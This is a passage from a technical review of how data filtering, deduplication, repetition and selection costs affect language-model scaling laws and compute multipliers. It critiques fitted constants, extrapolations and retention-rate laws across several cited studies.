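The first claim is worth taking seriously because the models share one design and one training program, so the data are the only planned difference. The filters also shift the constants in a similar way on many test texts, which random noise in the evaluations would not do. Some theories predict that exponents depend on the data, for example on how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. Ardalani and colleagues tested that prediction and found little support for it. The steepness of the fall had a correlation of −0.37 with α and almost none with β.

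### How far the fits can be trusted

The claimed factor of 182 in the ratio of tokens to parameters corresponds to only a 13- or 14-fold disagreement about the best model size. At a fixed compute budget, a model that is 14 times smaller can train on 14 times as many tokens, so the ratio changes by a factor of about 14².

Much of that disagreement comes from extrapolation. The largest runs on filtered data used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and Llama 3.1 405B used 20,000 times as much compute. According to the fits, the best ratio grows as C^0.045 for the starting crawl and as C^0.402 after offensive pages are removed. Over a 20,000-fold increase in compute, that difference in exponents multiplies the gap between the two by 34. If these two datasets are the extremes, the gap is a factor of about 5 at the largest compute tested and 182 at the compute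 of Llama 3.1 405B.

The gain from deduplication depends even more on extrapolation. The next table shows how much more compute the dataset with duplicates needs to match the one without, calculated from the published constants. The last column repeats the calculation with an irreducible loss of 0.05 for both datasets and all other constants unchanged.

| Compute with duplicates removed | Multiplier with the fitted E | Multiplier with the same E |
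|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 13 | 6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 18 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | about 120 | 1.4 |

A 100-fold gain appears only near 10²⁷ FLOPs, about 500,000 times the compute of the largest run. (The published curves extend to 10³⁵.) The gain comes almost entirely from the difference between an E of 0.50 and an E of 0.05. Using a shared E without refitting the other constants is a crude test, but the gain then shrinks with scale, because the deduplicated data have the lower compute exponent.

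The other deduplication figures are also inconsistent. Ardalani and colleagues report that training on data with both exact and near-duplicates removed needs a tenth of the compute needed with exact deduplication alone, and a three-hundredth of the compute needed with no deduplication. But at any one loss, a 100-fold gain from exact deduplication and a further 10-fold gain from removing near-duplicates would multiply to 1,000, not 300. The three figures must therefore refer to different points on the curves or be rough readings.

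Even the 13-fold gain at 10²¹ FLOPs is doubtful. At that budget, the constants imply an optimal model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 59 billion tokens if duplicates are removed, and one with 220 million parameters trained on 770 billion tokens if they are kept. The second token count is 19 times that of the longest run on filtered data. It is also hard to see why removing a sixth of a dataset would make the optimal model 13 times larger.

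The predicted losses are also strange. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens with duplicates, the constants give a loss of 9.2, while the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 2.5. Guessing uniformly among the vocabulary's 128,000 tokens would give 11.8. The numbers would make more sense as perplexities, but perplexity cannot go below 1, and all five values of E are at most 0.50.

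Low values of E are a problem however E is interpreted, because the irreducible loss can't be lower than the entropy of the test text. An irreducible loss of 0.05 would mean that ordinary English is almost perfectly predictable.

In the experiments with rewritten text, Ardalani and colleagues had a language model rephrase web pages, and they trained for up to 200 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. Four datasets from this group, including a control of ordinary Common Crawl text, have an E between 1.41 and 1.53. The control has a β of 0.32, nearly twice the value for several of the filtered crawls. The test texts were not identical, but longer training probably accounts for much of the difference, because only long runs get close enough to the loss floor, E, to estimate it.

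A mixture with two thirds question-and-answer text is better at 10²¹ FLOPs, but one with a third overtakes it somewhat above 10²⁴. This crossover is more believable than those among the filters, though it is still at hundreds of times the compute of the largest run and depends on a difference of 0.12 in E.

### The defence of the fits

Ardalani and colleagues examined this problem in an appendix. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 299 combinations of training set and test text, and E came out below 0.1 in 59 percent of them. The share was 82 percent for fits with fewer than 30 runs and 26 percent for fits with more than 45. When training and test text came from the same source, E became measurable only once the grid extended to at least 2 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens.

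They then added a penalty that pulls E towards a target calculated from word frequencies. The share of fits with an E below 0.1 fell to 3.3 percent, and the filters still had clearly different constants. They conclude that the differences come from the data and not only from unstable fits.

This argument against pure noise is reasonable but has gaps. The target for E is only 5 percent of a word-frequency entropy. For a text with an entropy of 10 bits per token, that is about 0.35 nats, so the penalty keeps E away from zero but doesn't bring it near a realistic value. The target also depends on the training set, so the fit has a difference between datasets built into it. The typical uncertainty of a predicted loss was still 16 percent, and an error of 1 percent is enough to distort a compute multiplier.

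Agreement between test texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same trained models produced all the scores. If some models trained badly, their scores will be worse on every test text. This could easily have happened, since all the models used the same peak learning rate of 0.0003, regardless of their size or data. The runs on 100 million tokens also had only 100 updates, because each batch contained 1 million tokens. Poorly trained small models make a curve look too steep, and if this effect differs between datasets, it will look like a difference in exponents.

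A simpler test, without fits, would be to rank the datasets by measured loss at a small model size and again at a large one. Ardalani and colleagues have models of many sizes for each dataset, so they could run this test, and the result would be directly comparable with those from DCLM and *DataDecide*.

### Evidence for steadier exponents

In the Apple study, the best ratio was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every data selection method, with no clear trend as compute grew. This is hard to reconcile with a 182-fold spread. The exponent for tokens, β, was also stable. On held-out text from each dataset, it was 0.328 without filtering and 0.336, 0.330 and 0.313 when the filter kept the top 30, 10 and 3 percent. These differences are much smaller than the widths of the 95 percent intervals, the narrowest of which runs from 0.310 to 0.376.

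However, the two studies measured different things. The Apple study tested each model on text like its own training data, while Ardalani and colleagues used the same test texts for every model. The results are less clear for benchmark answers, where the Apple models also share a test text. For ARC-Easy, β was 0.36 without filtering and 0.50 with the top 10 percent, and the intervals (0.30 to 0.48 and 0.44 to 0.58) barely overlap. Filtering may well change how fast models improve on a particular skill without changing the general trend.

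Earlier work on machine translation also points towards stable exponents. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the quality of the training sentence pairs. Filtering the pairs or adding random noise mainly changed the coefficient and hardly affected the exponent, so a constant factor of extra data could make up for the noise. Replacing human translations with machine-made ones (back-translation) did worsen the exponent.

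Results from translation models suggest that removing bad text may act mostly like a constant multiplier, while replacing text with machine-written text may change how a model scales. But translation models learn a much narrower task from much cleaner data, and the evidence on web filters is too mixed to confirm this difference.

### When a single scale is enough

Comparing methods at a single scale suits early research, when there are many candidates and most are clearly worse than the best. Training one model per dataset is enough to discard the weak ones, and using a likelihood score further reduces the compute needed. None of the evidence suggests that a large, repeatable lead at 1 billion parameters usually turns into a loss at 7 billion.

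A comparison at one scale can't show how best to split compute between parameters and tokens, or how much compute a filter saves, because the savings depend on the slope of the baseline's scaling curve. In the Apple study, researchers tested design choices with 7-billion-parameter models, then fitted scaling laws to check the rankings and calculate the compute multipliers.

Showing a crossover also requires a fitted law, or at least runs at two well-separated scales, and the most convincing crossovers lie inside the tested range. If one dataset leads clearly at 10²⁰ FLOPs and another at 10²², the uncertainty in the irreducible loss E hardly matters. A crossover at 10²⁵ inferred from runs of up to 10²¹ depends on the estimate of E, and another reasonable fit may move it by several orders of magnitude or remove it. Rankings are least reliable when the datasets are close, because even a slight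 difference in slope can reverse a small lead.

Loss can be extrapolated accurately when the data stay the same. Bu and colleagues predicted the final loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to within 0.3 percent. They extrapolated over a factor of 130 in compute, using much smaller models and three early checkpoints of the large one. But at that scale the reducible loss is only about 0.11 out of a total of 0.80, so an error of 0.3 percent in the total would still change a compute multiplier by about 13 percent, and comparing two datasets involves two such errors.

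## How much data to keep, and what happens when it runs out

A strict filter leaves better text but less of it. The best fraction of text to keep rises with compute, even when every model has enough fresh text. Once a run needs more tokens than the filter keeps, developers must also choose between repeating the selected text and loosening the filter to include worse text.

### The best retention rate with fresh data

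*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested its own filter on the Nemotron-CC pool at four retention rates: 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of tokens. No model repeated any text. According to the fitted curves, keeping 3 percent is best below about 10²¹ FLOPs, 10 percent around 10²², and 30 percent beyond 10²³. A power law summarises the trend:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the best retention rate in percent. On the DCLM pool, which here means the 24 trillion tokens left after the RefinedWeb rules, the best rate rises more slowly:

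F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14

| Compute (FLOPs) | Nemotron-CC | DCLM pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |
| 10²⁵ | 71% | 19% |
| 10²⁶ | above 100% | 26% |

The runs used to fit these laws used at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so every row after the first is an extrapolation. The study's figure of 30 percent at 10²³ FLOPs is the best of the four tested rates, while the power law gives 22 percent.

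Under the Nemotron-CC law, the best share of data to keep reaches 100 percent near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, where the filter would stop being useful. Under the DCLM law, it doesn't reach 100 percent until about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. The two laws agree at 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the gap comes entirely from their exponents, each estimated from four retention rates. The gap may reflect real differences between the pools. Nemotron-CC has fewer near-duplicates and includes 1.9 trillion tokens of text rewritten by language models. Models trained on unfiltered Nemotron-CC do better than models trained on unfiltered DCLM, so the text that a filter rejects is probably worth more in Nemotron-CC.

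Most of the rise seems to come from larger models rather than longer training. For a model with 6.6 billion parameters, the best rate on Nemotron-CC grows only as D^0.13, and the study found no point below 10²⁴ FLOPs where it switched from 10 to 30 percent. On the compute-optimal path, N and D each grow roughly as C^0.5. If the best rate is a power of N times a power of D, the exponents are therefore about 0.37 for N and 0.13 for D. The study attributes the effect of model size to larger models' ability to learn from noisier and more varied text.

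This matters for overtrained models. Training the 6.6-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a production model, takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. At that budget, the compute-optimal law gives a retention rate of 35 percent, but the law for this model size gives 13 percent. Since 13 percent of Nemotron-CC is only 0.8 trillion tokens, training would take 18 passes over them. Both laws assume that no text is repeated.

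Compute-optimal runs reach the same limit at higher compute. At the ratio the study found optimal, about 11 tokens per parameter, a run above about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs needs more tokens than either pool has left after filtering at the best retention rate.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues published the standard law for repeated data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). It replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number of effective tokens:

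D_eff = D × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)))

D is now the number of different tokens, and r is the number of extra passes after the first. However long training continues, all the repeats together are worth at most R* first passes. If R* were 15, four epochs would be worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, ten would be worth 7.8, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 16. This fits the paper's practical rule that returns diminish noticeably only after about four epochs.

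*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* generalises this law to any tokens derived from a fixed corpus, including paraphrases:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D′ is the number of derived tokens, and η is the token effectiveness, the value of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh one. For repetition, D′ equals rD, and

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

With a constant R*, this is the law of Muennighoff and colleagues. The newer work instead lets the ceiling vary:

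R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The researchers fitted it to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. For repetition, they found ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Because these are almost equal, model size nearly cancels out and R* falls roughly as D^−0.42, so repeats of a larger corpus are worth less. The table applies the fitted constants to models with 20 tokens per parameter and, in the last row, to a trillion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline.

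| Different tokens | Parameters | Ceiling R* |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 30 million | 14 |
| 12 billion | 600 million | 4.0 |
| 140 billion | 7 billion | 1.5 |
| 3.8 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.4 |

Only the first two rows are within the tested range. The result in the last row depends heavily on the choice of law. With a constant R* of 15, the roughly five passes this model needs are equivalent to about 18 trillion fresh tokens, close to the 20 trillion required at the usual ratio. With the fitted ceiling of 0.4, they are equivalent to about 5 trillion.

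Held-out runs support the varying ceiling, since a constant R* gave about 40 percent more error on them. But ρ is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.71 to −0.15, and a law fitted to the two smallest model sizes mispredicted larger models' losses by about 8 percent. Theory doesn't clearly support the trend either. The paper cites a proof by Yan and colleagues that larger models can make better use of repeated data in linear regression. The formula also cannot describe a model that gets worse with further repetition, because η never falls below zero.

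Paraphrasing is an alternative to plain repetition. In the same experiments, a small language model rewrote each document as questions, tables or other formats. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing had the higher ceiling for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition had the higher ceiling for models above about 190 million.

### Repeating good text or adding worse text

We can also use the repetition law to predict when a strict filter should do worse than a loose one. Suppose a pool has 1,000 billion tokens and a filter keeps the best 100 billion. Suppose also that each selected token is worth 2.6 ordinary ones, based on DCLM-Baseline's average compute multiplier of 2.6 over its unfiltered pool, and that R* is 15 for both datasets.

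| Tokens trained on | Epochs of filtered data | Worth in ordinary tokens | Epochs of full pool | Worth in ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 260 billion | 0.1 | 100 billion |
| 1,000 billion | 10 | 2,020 billion | 1 | 1,000 billion |
| 4,000 billion | 40 | 3,870 billion | 4 | 3,720 billion |
| 10,000 billion | 100 | 4,150 billion | 10 | 7,770 billion |

The filtered set is still twice as good after ten epochs, and the full pool overtakes it after about 42. With an R* of 3, the full pool would catch up after ten epochs. If training continued indefinitely, a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool would stay ahead only if each token it kept were worth more than ten ordinary ones. This calculation treats quality as a fixed multiplier on each token's value and ignores model size, but it gives a useful picture of the experiments.

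This kind of reversal first appeared in models of images and text. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million captioned images. They compared the whole pool with the 10 percent that pass the LAION filter, which keeps images that closely match their captions. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered images scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million, the model trained on the whole pool scored higher. By then, the first model had gone through the filtered images about 35 times, and the second had gone through the whole pool 3.5 times.

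Their scaling law makes each pass less useful than the one before. The error falls as n^b, where n is the number of examples seen and b is a negative exponent that measures how useful the data are. On pass k + 1, the exponent is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of passes that halves it. For data ranked by another filter, b was −0.18 for the top tenth and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. After about four passes, the best images were less useful than the fourth tenth was on its first pass. For accuracy on ImageNet, the law gave a best retention rate of 10 percent up to 100 million examples, 20 percent up to 350 million and 30 percent beyond that.

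These thresholds shouldn't be carried over to language models, because CLIP learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset. Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool.

For language models, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared up to ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch of the RefinedWeb set it came from, which is ten times larger. The total number of training tokens was the same, but the repeated set had fewer unique tokens. The repeated set performed better at every compute budget tried, but only after the researchers increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation of the training text. The table gives average scores over DCLM's 22 tasks for models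 with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs lowered performance by 6.1 points with the default weight decay and by 2.7 with the best one. Using the same weight decay for every filter would therefore make strict filters look worse than they are. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs.

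The fitted token-effectiveness law roughly agrees with this experiment. For 25 billion unique tokens and a model of this size, R* is about 3, so ten epochs are worth 97 billion fresh tokens. Multiplying by 2.6 gives 253 billion ordinary tokens, compared with 252 billion in the RefinedWeb run. The law therefore predicts a tie, but the filtered set was ahead in the experiment.

Fang and colleagues expect that when data are much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would beat many epochs of the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline. Their experiments show that larger models tolerate less repetition if the number of training tokens stays the same.

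Better documents can be repeated more often than weaker ones. Fang and colleagues built a 280-billion-token version of DCLM-Baseline that kept the original's many near-copies, then drew 138 billion tokens from it in different ways. Training on a sample that kept the original pattern of copies gave a score of 34.1. Using as many different documents as possible raised the score to 40.4, and giving the best-scoring documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer raised it to 41.2. The gain over maximum variety is small, but a graded scheme like this can keep a weaker document without repeating it as often as the best ones.

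### The best loss at any cost

Mohri and colleagues ask which dataset gives the lowest loss if compute is unlimited. For a dataset S, they define

L*(S) = the lowest loss over all model sizes and training lengths

A compute multiplier measures something different. A filter can save half the compute at every feasible scale and still have a worse L*. The filter's multiplier is zero for any loss that only the unfiltered pool can reach, because no amount of compute on the filtered data is enough to reach it.

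The study trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the raw 240-trillion-token pool, tuning training length and weight decay for each model size. The score was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. On the smallest sample, the study compared the raw text with the output of five filters.

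| Filter | Tokens kept | Left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English pages only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

With enough training, the raw sample beat all five filters for models with 330 million parameters or more. Its lowest loss was 3.37, reached with a 1-billion-parameter model, and larger models might have lowered it further. Even on English test texts, the raw sample beat the English filter, which had removed nearly three quarters of the tokens.

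With the 15-million-parameter model, raw text showed no sign of ever overtaking the four milder filters. As models grew, raw text overtook them after fewer training tokens. Repetition alone can't explain this pattern, because the effective-token calculation above gives the same crossing point for every model size. The pattern fits the Apple study's finding that larger models prefer looser filters.

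DCLM-Baseline was at an obvious disadvantage because 14 million tokens are very few for a language model. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules left, and raw text still did better. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

To see how much junk a model can tolerate, they added two kinds of bad text to the 670-million-token sample. The first, random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, hurt small models, but the damage shrank as models grew. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order. For the 330-million-parameter model, adding shuffled pages improved the loss after about 11 billion training tokens, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. With that much, the largest amount tested, the model had not caught up by the end of training.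 A shuffled page still contains information, since "France" and "Paris" appear together whatever the order.

Their explanation is that a large model can learn good and bad text separately, while a small one has to compromise. They prove this for a very simple case, a linear model of rank r that learns several tasks with inputs that never overlap. Its lowest possible error is

noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

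where the σ values, in decreasing order, measure how much each independent pattern in the data contributes. A model with a high enough rank has no terms left in the sum, so additional tasks cost it nothing. With a lower rank, junk can take the place of something useful. Real language models are far more complicated, so this shows that the explanation is possible rather than that it is right.

Separation has limits. At the very start of a document, a model cannot tell whether the words will be in order, and on the first token the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage. False statements in well-written text are a more serious problem because nothing marks them as bad. Mohri and colleagues give a formula for when a filter helps with them. Let p be the share of relevant documents that support the right answer, and suppose the filter keeps a fraction t of these and a fraction w of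 the others. Filtering then lowers the loss on that answer by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/t)

If half the documents are right and the filter keeps wrong ones half as often as right ones, the loss falls by 0.29. If 90 percent are right, the same filter lowers the loss by only 0.05. A filter that removes right documents more often than wrong ones raises the loss, which can happen when a strict filter discards most of the web's documents on a rare subject.

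They also had a language model judge web pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. At that ratio, even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only about 0.08. But the sample covers textbook subjects with distinctive keywords, and errors may be more common on disputed or commercial topics.

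### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossing point for RefinedWeb changes with pool size. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch of raw text to beat the best RefinedWeb result with a 670-million-token pool, three epochs with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as many training tokens. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text beat the best RefinedWeb result with the smallest pool but not with the largest.

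The extrapolation to the full pool uses two training recipes. One uses a fixed 600 training tokens per parameter, following the model DeepSeek V4, and the other fixes the number of epochs at four. Under both recipes, the compute at the crossing follows a power law in pool size, and both laws predict a crossing near 10³⁰ FLOPs for a pool of 240 trillion tokens.

Both laws use the same measured crossings, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The laws also describe very different models. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs, while training for four epochs implies about 170 trillion parameters.

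The larger problem is how far the fit must be extrapolated. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, and the measured samples span only a factor of 15. Over that extrapolation, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted compute by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of more than 150. Each model size supplies one point to the fit, and some of those points are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossing. With so few points, an R² above 0.99 is weak evidence that the fit holds for a pool thousands of times larger.

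The full pool also has a higher share of duplicate pages than a small random sample. Fang and colleagues found 33 percent near-duplicates in one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83 percent in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A single epoch over the full pool therefore already repeats a lot of text. This affects both raw text and RefinedWeb, so it could move the crossing in either direction.

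The general trend is more credible than the specific figure of 10³⁰ FLOPs. A filter that keeps 13 percent of a pool will run out of fresh text long before the pool does, and the experiments found a crossing at every pool size for large enough models. But the result is no reason to stop filtering data for today's largest English models. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for the largest runs, and 10³⁰ is 2,000 times as much. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030. If compute kept growing at the rate those two figures imply, a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would come around 2032.

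The crossing could matter much sooner for small pools. The compute needed to reach it grows roughly with the square of the pool size, judging from the 1-billion-parameter model's crossing on 10 billion tokens, at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the projection for 240 trillion tokens. On that trend, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs would reach the crossing for a raw pool of about 6 trillion tokens. A developer with a large budget who is training on a language with little web text might therefore already do better with a very loose filter.

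The 10³⁰ figure also applies only to basic cleaning, while the Apple study's retention laws describe when to stop selecting among pages that are already clean. A developer could reach the point where that selection should stop long before raw web text became worth using.

### Labelling text instead of discarding it

If large models benefit from poor text once they can distinguish it from good text, developers could label the text by quality. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. They put an overall label, from low to high, in front of each rated document and trained a model on the label and text together. When using the trained model, they put a label in front of the prompt to request the quality they wanted.

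They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens and labelled only selected mathematics and code. With the labels, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7 percent. Accuracy rose from 35.8 to 50.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.4 to 42.7 percent on MMLU, but fell from 58.1 to 56.1 percent on ARC-Challenge. When they continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, they reached the same scores with labelled data using up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute for labelling.

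Labels may also make repetition more useful. In those continued runs, which lasted up to 16 epochs, ordinary training on code levelled off at a lower HumanEval accuracy than training on labelled data reached.

The method has not yet been tested on the kind of text that web filters discard. Cui and colleagues used collections already curated by others, and the gains were largest in mathematics and code. Labelling every document, including ordinary web pages, gave about the same average score as labelling only 15 percent of the data (53.2 and 53.1), and they describe the quality signal on web pages as noisier. One could test the method directly by adding labels to the raw samples that Mohri and colleagues used and measuring whether raw text overtakes RefinedWeb at a lower compute budget.

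## Costs and training choices that a compute multiplier leaves out

The sixth premise behind a claim such as "this filter is worth twice the compute" is that the multiplier leaves out only a small amount of compute, including what is used to select the data and to run experiments comparing selections. A multiplier for compute-optimal models may also be wrong for the overtrained models that many developers deploy. Most models are trained further on other data after pretraining, which could enlarge or erase a filter's advantage.

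### The cost of selection

A net multiplier counts the compute spent on selection as part of the method's cost:

M_net = C_baseline / (C_method + C_selection)

If selection takes a fraction s of the method's training compute, M_net is M / (1 + s).

Scoring documents with a language model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, because the model only makes predictions. Scoring the 24 trillion tokens of the cleaned DCLM pool with an 85-million-parameter model therefore takes 2 × (8.5 × 10⁷) × (2.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so s is 0.69. The table shows how a multiplier of 1.8 changes as developers spread the scoring compute over more training.

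| Training that uses the scored pool | Training compute | s | Net multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Ten such models | 5.9 × 10²² | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| One 7B model, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²³ | 0.006 | 1.79 |

The first row is pessimistic, because a developer who needs only 140 billion tokens doesn't have to score the whole pool. The Apple study set its thresholds from a sample of 100,000 documents. With a threshold in hand, one can score documents until enough have passed. If the scorer has n parameters and the filter keeps a fraction F of the tokens, collecting D tokens means scoring D/F, and

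s = (2nD/F) / (6ND) = n / (3NF)

At a retention rate of 10 percent, s (scoring compute divided by training compute) is 0.04 for the 85-million-parameter scorer and 3.3 for a scorer as large as the model being trained. With the larger scorer, the filter would need a multiplier above 4.3 to save any compute.

A fastText classifier needs almost none of this compute. The Apple study used vectors of 128 numbers for words and word pairs, or roughly 256 additions per token. Scoring the entire pool therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about a millionth of the smallest training run in the table. The study also tried language models with 85 million and 302 million parameters as scorers. These predicted which documents belonged in the top 10 percent with up to 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for fastText. But models trained on their selections scored 61.5 to 61.9 on the ten benchmarks,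 slightly below the 62.2 for fastText. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) also reports better results with fastText than with a language-model classifier after 100 billion training tokens, although the two classifiers differed in more than their design. In the experiments with mixed data, the fastText selection did better only after about 60 billion tokens.

Some methods use large models once, to work out what to look for, and then apply a filter that takes little compute. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) used models with 7 to 65 billion parameters to score about 0.6 billion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The final filtering needed no GPUs. The paper's figure for the scoring is 25 hours on one H100. At the speed of DCLM's standard run, it would take about 110 hours, which is still only 3 percent of that run's compute.

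### Methods that count their own cost

The most thorough test of selection under a fixed total budget comes from fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, required the cost of training on the selected set S, plus the cost of scoring every example x in the full set 𝒟, to stay within a budget K:

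C_train(S) + Σ C_score(x) ≤ K, summed over all x in 𝒟

They compared random selection with four other methods by fine-tuning more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on up to about 100 million tokens.

| Method | How it scores an example | Selection cost (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | words shared with examples of the target task | 10⁸ |
| Embed | similarity according to a small neural network | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
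| PPL | how well a 7B model predicts it | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| LESS | whether training on it would lower the loss on the target task | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, half the compute needed to choose examples with LESS. When Yin and Rush counted training compute alone, LESS was consistently the best method. When they also counted selection compute, BM25 and Embed did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. PPL and LESS were worth their extra compute only for the 70-billion-parameter model, when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the examples. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for PPL to be worth its compute, and about 10 times as large for LESS. Reusing the LESS calculations for several tasks also helps, but with a 7-billion-parameter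 model it took 20 tasks for LESS to beat the methods that need less compute.

These ratios don't carry over directly to pretraining, where runs are far longer and one scored pool can serve many models, but counting the compute spent on selection has changed comparisons there too. MATES, a pretraining method, repeatedly trains a small selector to predict which documents will help the model most at its current stage. In measurements from *DAiSy* (2026), selection took 37.0 of MATES's 66.5 GPU-hours, so MATES would need a multiplier of about 2.3 on training alone to break even. The rival method in *DAiSy* adds about 5.6 percent to the training FLOPs. *BLISS* (2025), another alternative, reports better average performance than MATES with less total compute. Both sets of MATES figures come from papers proposing competing methods, and a selector of fixed size would take a smaller share of the compute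 in a larger run.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) report compute use in *DataRater* in enough detail to calculate a net multiplier. They trained a 50-million-parameter model to rate text by how much it speeds up learning, then used the ratings to filter data for models with up to 1 billion parameters. In the best case, the filtered run needed 46.6 percent less compute than the baseline, including the compute used to rate the text, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. Training the rater took another 58.4 percent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. For a single run, the total is 0.534 + 0.584 = 1.118 times the baseline's compute, and the net multiplier is 0.89. It rises to 1.2 if two such runs share the rater and to 1.7 if ten do. On C4, which was already clean, the gains were small, and on some measures the filtered runs never reached the baseline's score.

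In continued pretraining on a specialised subject, savings in tokens and total compute can also differ. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion selected medical tokens did better than one trained on 10 billion unselected tokens. Selection reduced the number of tokens tenfold but GPU-hours only 3.9-fold.

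### The cost of the experiments

Training the grid of models used to fit a multiplier also takes compute. The Apple study used eight model sizes from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and eight token counts from 1.1 to 152 billion. Adding up 6ND over this grid gives about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs per dataset, four times the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. The 11 datasets together took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

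A filter with a multiplier of 1.8 saves 44 percent of the baseline's compute. A developer who fits curves for two datasets and adopts the better one therefore saves more compute than the grids used if the baseline run would have taken more than about 10²³ FLOPs. For all 11 datasets, the threshold is about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. In either case, the grids use a negligible amount of compute compared with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. A university group training one small model would do better to download a public dataset.

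### Why developers overtrain

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the compute for running the finished model to the training cost. For a target loss ℓ and an expected D_inf tokens of use, they look for the N and D that

minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

The second term grows with N but not with D, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained for longer to reach the same loss. They calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects users to process 2 trillion tokens, would save 17 percent of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data would save 28 percent. These examples use the original Chinchilla constants,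 so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the advantage of a smaller model under heavy use follows from the cost formula.

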